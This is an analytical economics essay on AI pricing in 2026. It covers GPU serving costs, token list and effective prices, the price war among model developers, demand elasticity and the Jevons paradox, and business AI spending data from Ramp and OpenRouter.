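Existing data and connections also make it harder for customers to switch. After ten years, a company's Salesforce system may contain hundreds of its own rules about products, prices and approvals, many of them recorded nowhere else. Vendors can also make leaving harder. PYMNTS reports that ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now require outside AI agents to reach customer data through metered connections, so a customer that keeps its records with the vendor but uses its own agent for the work may still have to pay the vendor.

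Bain finds that customers would prefer to buy AI products from their existing suppliers, because they trust them and expect them to last, but that most suppliers haven't yet offered anything compelling. Trust gives established vendors time to respond and may let them charge more than an unknown rival could. A large enough difference in cost should eventually outweigh that trust.

### Discounts for customers who could leave

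A customer can use the option of leaving to negotiate a lower price. Suppose the firm in the example could maintain its own CRM in three hours a week. Building would then cost $163,500 over five years, or $32,700 a year, and the firm could reasonably ask its vendor for 18% off the $40,000 annual subscription. The vendor would probably agree if it believed the firm would otherwise leave, because serving one more customer costs it far less than $32,700 a year.

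The discount wouldn't appear in any price list. The vendor can give it only to customers who are likely to leave and charge everyone else full price. Large companies with their own programmers can credibly threaten to leave, while a firm of ten people with no technical staff usually can't.

A vendor can't respond to a cheaper alternative with a lower price if it never hears about the alternative. SaaStr says it built its own marketing tool and a system for managing customer projects, and that two vendors each lost about $20,000 in sales without ever knowing why.

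Vendors do negotiate, as the discounts on Microsoft's Copilot and other AI products show. But these products are new and compete with other AI products, so the discounts are weaker evidence that the threat of building a replacement has lowered the price of established CRM or accounting software.

The producer price index for application software rose by 8% between December 2025 and March 2026. If such discounts were large and widespread, the index should have fallen. Some customers may have won good deals in those months, but price increases for other buyers more than offset them.

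## What determines the price of running an AI model?

A vendor that adds AI features to a program takes on a cost for every request, and in the circle model a large enough rise in serving cost cancels out what buyers gain from cheaper development. Most of this cost comes from GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The vendor either rents them or buys tokens from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which has chips of its own to pay for. In both cases the basic sum is

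cost per million tokens = chip rent per hour / millions of tokens produced per hour

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but it gives up the rent it could have charged others.

### From an hour of chip time to a token

A hypothetical developer rents a server with eight chips at $3 per chip per hour, or $24 an hour. If the server handles one request at a time and generates 100 tokens a second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $66.67.

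Batching greatly reduces this cost. To write each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many requests at once. If the server handles 100 requests together, each answer might slow to 40 tokens a second, but the total rises to 4,000 a second, or 14.4 million an hour. A million tokens then costs $1.67. Consistent with this trade-off between speed and cost, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge double for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick.

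Idle time raises the cost again. The developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour and pays for them even when they are idle. If the server is busy only half the time, the cost doubles to $3.33 per million tokens.

Larger models cost more to run because each token takes more calculation and the parameters take up more memory. The parameters of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, storing the model takes eight chips. Many developers now use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. That cuts the calculation per token about 18-fold, although the chips still have to store the whole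 model.

Input is cheaper than output because a model can process a whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. The model also saves its intermediate results from the prompt, and caching reuses them when the same text comes back. This helps agents most, since an agent resends the same instructions and history at every step. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the new prompt has to begin exactly like the old one for caching to work. The company's agents therefore add new material only at the end and always list their tools in the same order.

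### Lower costs despite higher rents

OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to make its serving software more efficient, according to an article the company published on 29 July. Sol rewrote the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic and found calculations that the chips could skip, do in advance or run in parallel. OpenAI says this work cut its end-to-end serving cost by 20%.

Sol also improved a technique called speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The improvement made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Distributing requests better among chips also saved money, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

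A 20% lower cost per token is equivalent to 25% more tokens from each hour of chip time. The table applies this gain in output to the hypothetical server and then raises the rent by 15%.

| Situation | Server rent per hour | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | $24.00 | 0.36 million | $66.67 |
| 100 requests at a time | $24.00 | 14.4 million | $1.67 |
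| Same, but busy half the time | $24.00 | 7.2 million | $3.33 |
| Same, with better software | $24.00 | 9.0 million | $2.67 |
| Same, with 15% higher rent | $27.60 | 9.0 million | $3.07 |

The cost per token is still 8% lower than before the software improved. Rents would have to rise by 25% to wipe out the gain.

The day after describing these savings, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI says in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it is passing its efficiency gains on to customers. Those gains could explain Terra's price cut, but hardly Luna's. If Luna's serving cost fell by 20%, the new price covers that cost only if the old cost was at most a quarter of the old price (0.2 / 0.8 = 25%). So either Luna had a gross margin of at least 75% before the cut, or OpenAI had made other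 large savings, or it now sells Luna at a loss. Competition probably mattered at least as much as the new software.

### The same ability gets cheaper, the best model doesn't

The price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the best available model rises. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report in which the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or nearly twentyfold per year.

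Prices per token can mislead, however, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They took scores and token counts from the research group Epoch AI and multiplied the tokens by the lowest prices available at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

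log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + d × time

where the score is on a scale that gives more weight to gains near the top. The coefficient d shows how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

| Benchmark | Cost falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
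| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

A factor below 1 would mean a rising cost, so the programming data, with only 13 observations, are compatible with no improvement. This uncertainty matters because programming is one of the main things businesses buy tokens for. The rates also vary with the models' ability. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing group of models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest group.

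Gundlach and colleagues also estimate where the savings come from. Any company can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to its cost. On the science benchmark, the cost of open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, compared with 5.3 for all models, so shrinking margins appear to have contributed a factor of about 1.2. Computing power became 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better models and software. On the mathematics benchmark, better models and software contribute a similar factor, 3.3, but shrinking margins contribute 2.5. These splits are rough because the confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily.

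Chip rents rose in 2026, so hardware may have slowed the fall in running costs. If rent per unit of computing rose by 15% in a year while models and software kept improving at the earlier rate of 3.2 times a year, the cost of a fixed level of ability would still fall by 64% (1.15 / 3.2 = 0.36).

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much, the best result costs ten times more. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, so the range is very approximate. The benchmarks also use exam questions, which may be a poor guide to the cost of office work.

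Du's March 2026 study estimates price trends from list prices, without adjusting for model ability. It sorts 62 hand-collected prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers by price per million input tokens. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier (below $0.50) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (up to $5). Flagship prices (above $5) showed no clear trend.

These declines are much slower than those that Gundlach and colleagues found, partly because the models in each tier kept getting better. Because the tiers are defined by price, a flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the top tier, so the method can't show that tier becoming really cheap. Du also applies the price limits inconsistently, since his example of falling middle-tier prices starts with GPT-4 at $30. Time explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in the middle tier.

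### List prices in 2026

The list prices of 2026 show a similar split between cheap and expensive models. The table gives prices per million tokens.

| Model | Date | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
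| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June | $1 | $0.10 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | By October | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Until 30 November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, as scheduled | From 1 December | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |

Between June and November, the per-token price of Anthropic's most expensive generally available model fell by 20%, and the input price of OpenAI's cheapest model fell by 90%. In both cases, buyers got a newer model as well as a lower price.

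Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of its restricted Mythos Preview model. The launch announcement carries a correction dated 9 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch that day. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the launch to March and links it to a jump in the average price Anthropic's customers paid, but a June launch can't have caused a jump in March.

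Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November price. A week after writing about that release, Willison reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. At the cheap end, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts. Haiku costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, while Luna's input price only doubles, and only above 272,000 tokens.

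Some low prices are temporary or conditional. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon with a published plan to double its price on 1 December. Meta offers its Muse Spark 1.2 model at $1.25 and $4.25, or at $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let the company use their data to improve its products.

The price of processing a text also depends on how many tokens the model divides it into. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same standard price as its predecessor, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but the new model divides text into smaller pieces. Willison found that it used 42% more tokens for an English document and 28% more for a Python program, while the count for a Chinese document hardly changed. At the same price per token, the English document therefore costs 42% more to process. An introductory discount of a third roughly offset this increase until the end of August.

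### What buyers paid

Hardly any large customer pays the list price on every token. Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, found that its customers paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, about a fifth of the list price for input tokens alone.

Caching accounts for much of the difference between a model's standard token prices and the average cost per token. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used about 58.7 million tokens, 98% of them cached input. At list prices they would have cost $82.92, or $1.41 per million, though the model's standard prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Without caching, the total would have been about $600.

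At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $32, or $0.54 per million, assuming Anthropic still charges 25% more than the input price to store text in the cache. The list price fell by 20%, but the effective price of Willison's day of work, which was an extreme case, fell by 62%. Most of the saving comes from cheaper cached input, which Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported then that the base price hadn't changed. The Free Press Journal put the saving from that first cut at about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for work that relies heavily on agents.

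Two indexes track effective prices across many buyers. Silicon Data, a company that tracks AI prices, weights each model's price by the number of tokens sold. Ramp bases its index on what its business customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) compares the two in October.

| Index | Peak in 2026 (per million tokens) | Change by late October |
|---|---|---|
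| Silicon Data | $2.07 in late May | −54% |
| Ramp | $1.22 in late February | −48% |

A fall looks largest when measured from a peak. Ramp's separate figure for all models in April was $0.72, only slightly above the $0.68 its index reached in September, although the two may be calculated differently. Ramp also revises its data. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which it published in September, still put the peak at $1.15 in March. YipitData, which tracks purchases made through cloud services and the platform OpenRouter, found that prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May, after much steeper falls in late 2025. It is therefore unclear how much prices rose in the first half of 2026, but the decline since the summer is well documented.

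Prices kept falling in the autumn. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price in Ramp's data fell by another 21% in a month.

### Price cuts, cheaper models or more caching?

The average price of a token can fall because developers charge less for the same model, buyers move to cheaper models, or more of the tokens come from the cache. Only a price cut makes the same work cheaper without the buyer changing anything.

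A user's bill can rise even as caching increases. If Willison's agents had read twice as much cached text that day, his effective price would have fallen from $1.41 to $1.21 per million tokens, but his bill would have risen from $83 to $141.

Phillips quotes people who stress different causes. Steve Hou of Silicon Data points to businesses sending work to open-weight models and to price cuts by the large developers. Chris Clark of OpenRouter emphasises agents, whose long sessions contain a lot of cached text.

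Open-weight models can't explain much of the fall in Ramp's index, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. In September Ramp estimated that 3.6% of businesses on its platform used open-weight models, and that estimate was probably too high. But some customers did move to cheaper models from the same two developers. The share of tokens from frontier models fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, and some companies now make a cheaper model the default for their staff.

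This shift was too small to account for most of the decline. Suppose that a frontier token costs three times as much as any other. A fall in the frontier share from 53% to 45% then lowers the average price by 8%. At ten times the price, it lowers the average by about 12%. From 1 August to early September, the effective price fell by 38% at OpenAI and by 22% at Anthropic, according to Roytburg. The frontier share was also higher in September than at the start of July, even though the average price had fallen. (Customers may have switched within each group, for example from Terra to Luna, and these figures would miss that.)

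Kharazian's figures for October also suggest that buyers were not mainly moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% while the average price fell by 21%. A shift to cheaper models should have reduced that share, unless their prices dropped even faster. Price cuts, including those on cached input, therefore look like the main cause of the lower average price in Ramp's data, with more caching as a likely second. It is impossible to say how much each contributed without knowing the share of cached tokens.

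### The price war

Du estimates that the market for running models became much less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. Concentration is usually measured by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a single seller would score 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal sellers to five. Under the circle model, markups should have fallen too.

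The best example of a rival undercutting a high price is from early 2025. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek then offered its R1 model at $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's earlier premium reflected market power rather than cost. Market power probably explains much of the premium, but R1 may also have been cheaper to run.

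By October 2026 open-weight models had come close to the best closed ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 and promised to release its parameters within two weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost twice as much per token. GPT-6 Astra, at five times the price, scored 53.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but that doesn't guarantee competition among the companies that run it. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, most of the seven providers that soon offered it through OpenRouter charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. K3's licence also requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot first. Open-weight models may therefore put more price pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than on each other.

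That pressure doesn't require many customers to switch. OpenAI's finance chief pointed out in September that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that OpenAI watches their prices. Roytburg also reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are in a price war with each other.

In early September, OpenAI's effective price was 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic's was 90 cents. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably had some pricing power but was losing it as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens. He now expects a third competitor. The share of businesses on Ramp's platform that paid SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, rose 2.2 percentage points from September to 6.3% in October.

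### Do costs exceed prices?

In a November article, Phillips argues that the AI industry's costs already exceed what it can charge and that the gap is widening. He cites the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026, while token prices fell. Memory has also become more expensive, including flash drives, whose prices jumped. AI chips mostly use a different kind of memory, but data centres need flash for storage, and higher part prices raise the cost of new servers, which helps keep GPU rental prices high.

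Rising chip rents and falling token prices squeeze margins, but we can't conclude from them that prices are below cost. The indexes measure only changes in rents and prices, so we also need to know the original margin and how many tokens each chip now produces. For example, if the price of a million tokens falls from $5 to $2.50, rents rise by 15% and better software cuts the cost by 20%, the new price may still exceed the cost, depending on what the cost was at the start.

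| Serving cost at the start | Serving cost now | Profit or loss per million tokens at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.84 | +$0.66 |
| $4.00 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

Both developers face the same market prices, but only one loses money. The example also assumes that they sell the same kinds of tokens as before. Some of the fall in the average price comes from cached tokens and smaller models, which have also lowered the average cost because they cost less to serve.

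Long rental contracts also delay the effect. A developer that signed a three-year contract at the old rent doesn't pay the new rent until the contract ends, though it might earn more by renting the chips to others.

Phillips's argument is stronger if the costs include everything the industry has invested. According to Goldman Sachs figures in his October article, the largest American cloud companies are on course to invest $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. A price can be well above the cost of serving one more request and still be far too low to pay for the data centres.

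### How long can low prices last?

Prices that cover serving costs can stay low for as long as competition lasts. If prices are below serving costs, falling costs may close the gap quite quickly. Fintech Brainfood cites an optimistic Goldman Sachs scenario in which the cost per token falls by 60 to 70% a year. If it fell by 65% a year, a developer that sells tokens at half their cost would break even after about eight months, provided it didn't cut its prices again. If rents also pushed costs up by 30% a year, breaking even would take between ten and eleven months.

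Competition between developers with idle chips can keep prices very low, because a developer gains from any sale that brings in more than the cost of the electricity it uses. Rising chip rents in 2026 suggest that chips are scarce, which makes such low prices less likely for now. If the data centres under construction eventually provide more capacity than customers need, chip rents and token prices could both fall.

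Developers might also accept losses to win customers they can charge more later, as in Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. This works best when customers find it hard to leave. Kharazian says that businesses can move billions of dollars of spending from one provider to another when a new model comes out, so a developer that gains market share through low prices may soon lose it. The developer therefore has less to gain from selling below cost, but it also risks losing customers if it raises prices.

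At the $4 and $20 in Google's schedule, Gemini 4 Carbon would cost as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 and twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers who find the cheaper models good enough could switch. If every developer raised its prices, buyers could still turn to companies that run open-weight models. But those companies rent the same kinds of chips, so higher rents would eventually raise their prices too.

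## Why can bills rise while each token gets cheaper?

The average price that businesses paid per token roughly halved between early 2026 and October. A bill also depends on how many tokens each task takes and how many tasks people run. Suppose a company pays $5 per million tokens, and its staff give a chatbot 1,000 tasks a month, each using 10,000 tokens. Each task costs 5 cents, so the monthly bill is $50.

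The price then falls by 80%, to $1 per million. The staff switch to an agent that needs ten times as many tokens per task, so a task now costs 10 cents, twice as much as before. They find the agent useful and run twice as many tasks, and the bill reaches $200:

0.2 (price) × 10 (tokens per task) × 2 (tasks) = 4 times the old bill

If the price had only halved and total token use had doubled, the bill would have stayed at $50. After an 80% price cut, total use has to rise fivefold to keep the bill at $50, and in the example it rose twentyfold.

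### Where the extra tokens go

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it as output. Buyers can usually choose how much reasoning they want. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost at several settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its drawings weren't always cheaper.

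| Reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents | 11.55 cents | −37% |
| Extra high | 33.85 cents | 17.70 cents | −48% |
| Max | 63.21 cents | 88.71 cents | +40% |

At the Max setting, the newer model wrote about 22,000 tokens, compared with 12,600 for the older one. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so some of the difference may be chance. But moving from High to Max made the newer model's drawing almost eight times as expensive, which far outweighs a 20% price cut. Buyers have quickly moved towards reasoning models like these, which went from none of the tokens on the platform OpenRouter to more than half, according to XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*.

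Agents use many more tokens because they resend their instructions and history at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, then over n steps the model reads

input tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2

A ten-step task takes 190,000 tokens and a forty-step task takes 1.96 million, so four times as many steps need about ten times as many tokens.

Caching makes this rereading cheaper but not free. On the day Claude Fable 5 came out, Willison's tokens would have cost $82.92 at list prices. Rereading accounted for $57.60 of that, and the text the model wrote accounted for about $15.

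Failed attempts add to the cost of each finished task. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, a task takes 1/p attempts on average. A model that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore costs 16 cents per finished task, while one that costs 12 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times out of ten costs about 13 cents. Any paid time spent noticing the first model's failures adds to its cost.

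Some agents also split a task among several other agents that work in parallel. This saves time but not tokens, because each agent has to read the background to the task. If five agents each read the same 50,000-token project description, the model processes 250,000 tokens before any agent starts work. In a review quoted by Willison, the programmer Theo Browne writes that GPT-6.2 Astra manages large groups of agents well. But when he asked it for a new video game level, it stopped after two hours to ask which of two video files with obscure names an agent should write to.

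Most business spending on tokens doesn't yet seem to come from agents working day and night without being asked. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their other card spending, and that the weekend share isn't growing. This is good evidence that large numbers of agents aren't writing software all weekend, but weaker evidence about agents that answer customers, since many businesses' customers also write mostly on weekdays.

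Finally, a new tokenizer, the part of a model that divides text into tokens, can produce more tokens from the same text. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5's tokenizer produces about 30% more than its predecessor's. The price per token would have to fall by about 23% to keep the cost of processing a text the same, since 1 / 1.3 is 0.77. The increase varies by language. Willison measured 33% for Spanish, less than for English but far more than for Chinese.

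### What it costs to run one benchmark

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on many models and publishes the cost of each run, which reflects differences in token use that a price list does not show. The table gives the results for four models in October 2026, using figures Willison collected. Token prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Score | Cost of the run |
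|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 | $10 | 53 | $2,407 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 53 | $5,324 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 58 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 53 | $13,129 |

A buyer can't tell from the price list whether a model with cheaper tokens will cost less to run. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score and the same prices for input and output, but Fable's run cost two and a half times as much, even though its cached input was cheaper. Opus 5.5 cost 64% more to run than Astra, although its tokens cost 60% less. Token price was a good guide for Argon and Fable, since Fable's price was five times Argon's and its run cost 5.5 times as much.

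Answers accounted for only $313, or 13%, of Argon's total cost. Reasoning cost $815, and the remaining $1,279 went on input, mostly for storing text in the cache.

Cheap models with the same token prices can also differ in cost per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember have identical token prices for shorter prompts. At their "extra high" reasoning settings, Artificial Analysis puts the average cost per task at 25 cents for Haiku, 12 cents for Ember and 10 cents for Luna. Haiku and Ember both score about 34, while Luna scores around 23. At its lowest setting, Haiku costs 4 cents per task, but its score falls to 19.

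A company's own work may differ a lot from these tests. A firm that mostly summarises letters would use few reasoning tokens with any of these models, so the token price would be a better guide to its costs. The surest way to compare models is to run a few dozen real tasks on each and divide each model's total cost by its number of usable results.

### When does a lower price raise spending?

For small changes, the price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in usage divided by the percentage fall in price. For changes as large as those in AI, simple percentages give inconsistent answers, so economists use logarithms:

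elasticity = ln(new usage / old usage) / ln(old price / new price)

If the price per token halves and usage doubles, the elasticity of demand is exactly 1 and spending stays the same. A price cut raises spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. For example, if the price halves and usage rises by only 50%, the elasticity is about 0.58 and the buyer spends 25% less.

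In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) explains the idea with bread. One shopper buys twice as many loaves when the price halves, which is an elasticity of 1. Another buys only 25% more, which Tunguz gives as 0.5. He uses simple percentages for the second shopper, while the formula above gives 0.32. With either figure, the second shopper spends less than before.

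People often explain rising AI bills by the Jevons paradox. Rickard's *Jevons Paradox and LLMs* says the paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it overall. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. Better steam engines got more work out of each tonne, and Britain burned more coal. In AI, computing power corresponds to the coal, and tokens correspond to the work the engines did.

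A rise in the number of tokens isn't enough to show a Jevons paradox, because total chip time must rise too. Suppose better software halves the chip time that each token needs, and the price halves too. If people then use 50% more tokens, total chip time and spending both fall by a quarter. Both rise only if people use more than twice as many tokens. If a developer cuts the price by accepting a lower profit margin, usage can also increase, but the paradox doesn't apply because efficiency hasn't changed.

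By mid-2026, many people claimed that AI already fit the pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. It quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who called this "Jevons paradox in action." The two changes cover different periods, and the spending figure comes from Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index, which Phillips describes as an average price per token, weighted by volume. If that is right, the doubling means that buyers were paying twice as much per token, whereas the Jevons argument depends on a falling price.

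Dubach (2026) argues in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that cheaper tokens alone don't raise revenue. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but by Dubach's account, prices have fallen almost as fast as volume has grown.

### What businesses on Ramp spent

Ramp has the most detailed public record of what companies pay for AI, drawn from the corporate cards and bill payments of more than 70,000 American businesses. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published around June 2026, reports that the top 1% of firms spent $7,449 per employee per month on AI, 14.1% more than a month earlier, while the median firm spent $11.38.

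| Median monthly AI spending per employee | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% of firms | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around June | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

AI spending per employee in the top 1% of companies didn't rise steadily. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gave the first estimate for July, which Ramp later raised to about $8,000. Ramp then put August at $7,205, down 9.7%, and pointed out that many engineers take holidays that month. October was 9% higher than September, so September must have been around $9,400. A 30% jump in one month is hard to believe, and Ramp may have revised August too. The trend since January is more reliable. *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026) reports that spending per employee had roughly tripled by October.

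Total spending on tokens stopped growing in August and September, even though businesses used more tokens. Phillips reports that Ramp had never seen this before. In October, Kharazian found that total AI spending, which also includes subscriptions, rose by 1.65%. Spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price fell by 21%. Token use must therefore have grown by somewhere between 27 and 29%:

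1.005 / 0.79 = 1.27 and 1.021 / 0.79 = 1.29

This gives an elasticity of between 1.02 and 1.09, so buyers spent almost the whole saving on more tokens and hardly anything beyond that.

Tunguz arrives at a much higher figure. He estimates that a price drop of 1% leads to 4.3% more tokens on Ramp. Over a longer period, from January 2025 to November 2026, token use by Ramp's customers rose 85-fold and spending 29-fold. (That implies that the average price fell to 34% of its starting level, while Tunguz gives 46%, so he must be measuring the price in some other way.)

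An elasticity should compare usage at two prices with everything else unchanged. Usage grew much faster than prices fell, but in these two years models also became far more capable, coding agents appeared, and many companies bought AI for the first time. The top firms more than doubled their spending between January and June 2026, when prices were near their peak, so cheaper tokens can't explain that surge. A calculation that credits all the growth in usage to lower prices greatly overstates their effect.

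Tunguz also cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as evidence that demand is elastic. But those six months ended before spending on Ramp levelled off, and better models and new customers, rather than lower prices, could also explain some of the growth.

#### Who these firms are

Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American business. In *TokenBudgeting*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) say they are much keener on technology than most companies. They estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well under $100 per employee a year, compared with $196 for the median firm on Ramp at October's rate. Ramp also sells tools for controlling spending, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills. Its card data can miss some of the largest buyers because they leave out direct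 contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces. Tunguz says nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those marketplaces.

Spending per employee varies widely between firms, even within this sample. In October, the median firm in the top 1% spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm overall. For two firms with 50 employees each, that would be $510,000 a month compared with $816. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the companies in Ramp's data.

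Spending per employee can be misleading for the firms that spend the most. Huang and colleagues note that many of them are start-ups whose own products run on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If ten people run an AI service with 100,000 users, the company's token bill comes mostly from serving those users, so the bill divided by ten is a poor measure of how much AI each employee uses.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, although they spent less than in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheap, fast models, so their usage could grow a lot without adding much to total spending. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) had already named cheaper models as a force that pushes spending down.

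### A check against OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one service, so its customers differ from Ramp's. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use rose 44-fold while the average price fell by 83%, so spending rose 7.6-fold.

Spending growth was closer to usage growth earlier in the year. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. In the most recent four weeks, usage grew by 39% while spending was roughly flat. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) shows a similar slowdown by calendar month, with spending growth falling from 40% in October to 8% in November.

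These figures exclude subscriptions, free models and anything bought directly from a developer. They also mix new demand with customers moving between channels. Still, two groups of buyers with very little in common both reached an elasticity close to 1 by the autumn.

A jump in one developer's sales after a price cut doesn't show that the whole market would spend more if everyone cut prices. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted its Terra and Luna models in the summer, their share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Demand for those two models was very elastic, but about three quarters of the gain in share came from other companies' models and the rest from other OpenAI models.

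A fixed budget also produces an elasticity of 1. A company that limits itself to $10,000 a month for tokens buys twice as many when the price halves and still spends $10,000. Many companies introduced such limits in 2026, which could be one reason spending levelled off while usage kept growing.

### Uber's budget

The best-known example is Uber, which used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in four months. Willison didn't find this very surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

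Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes. The company considers requests for more case by case. Under the standard limit, someone who uses two tools can spend up to $36,000 a year. Willison calculates that this is 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers, which is about $330,000.

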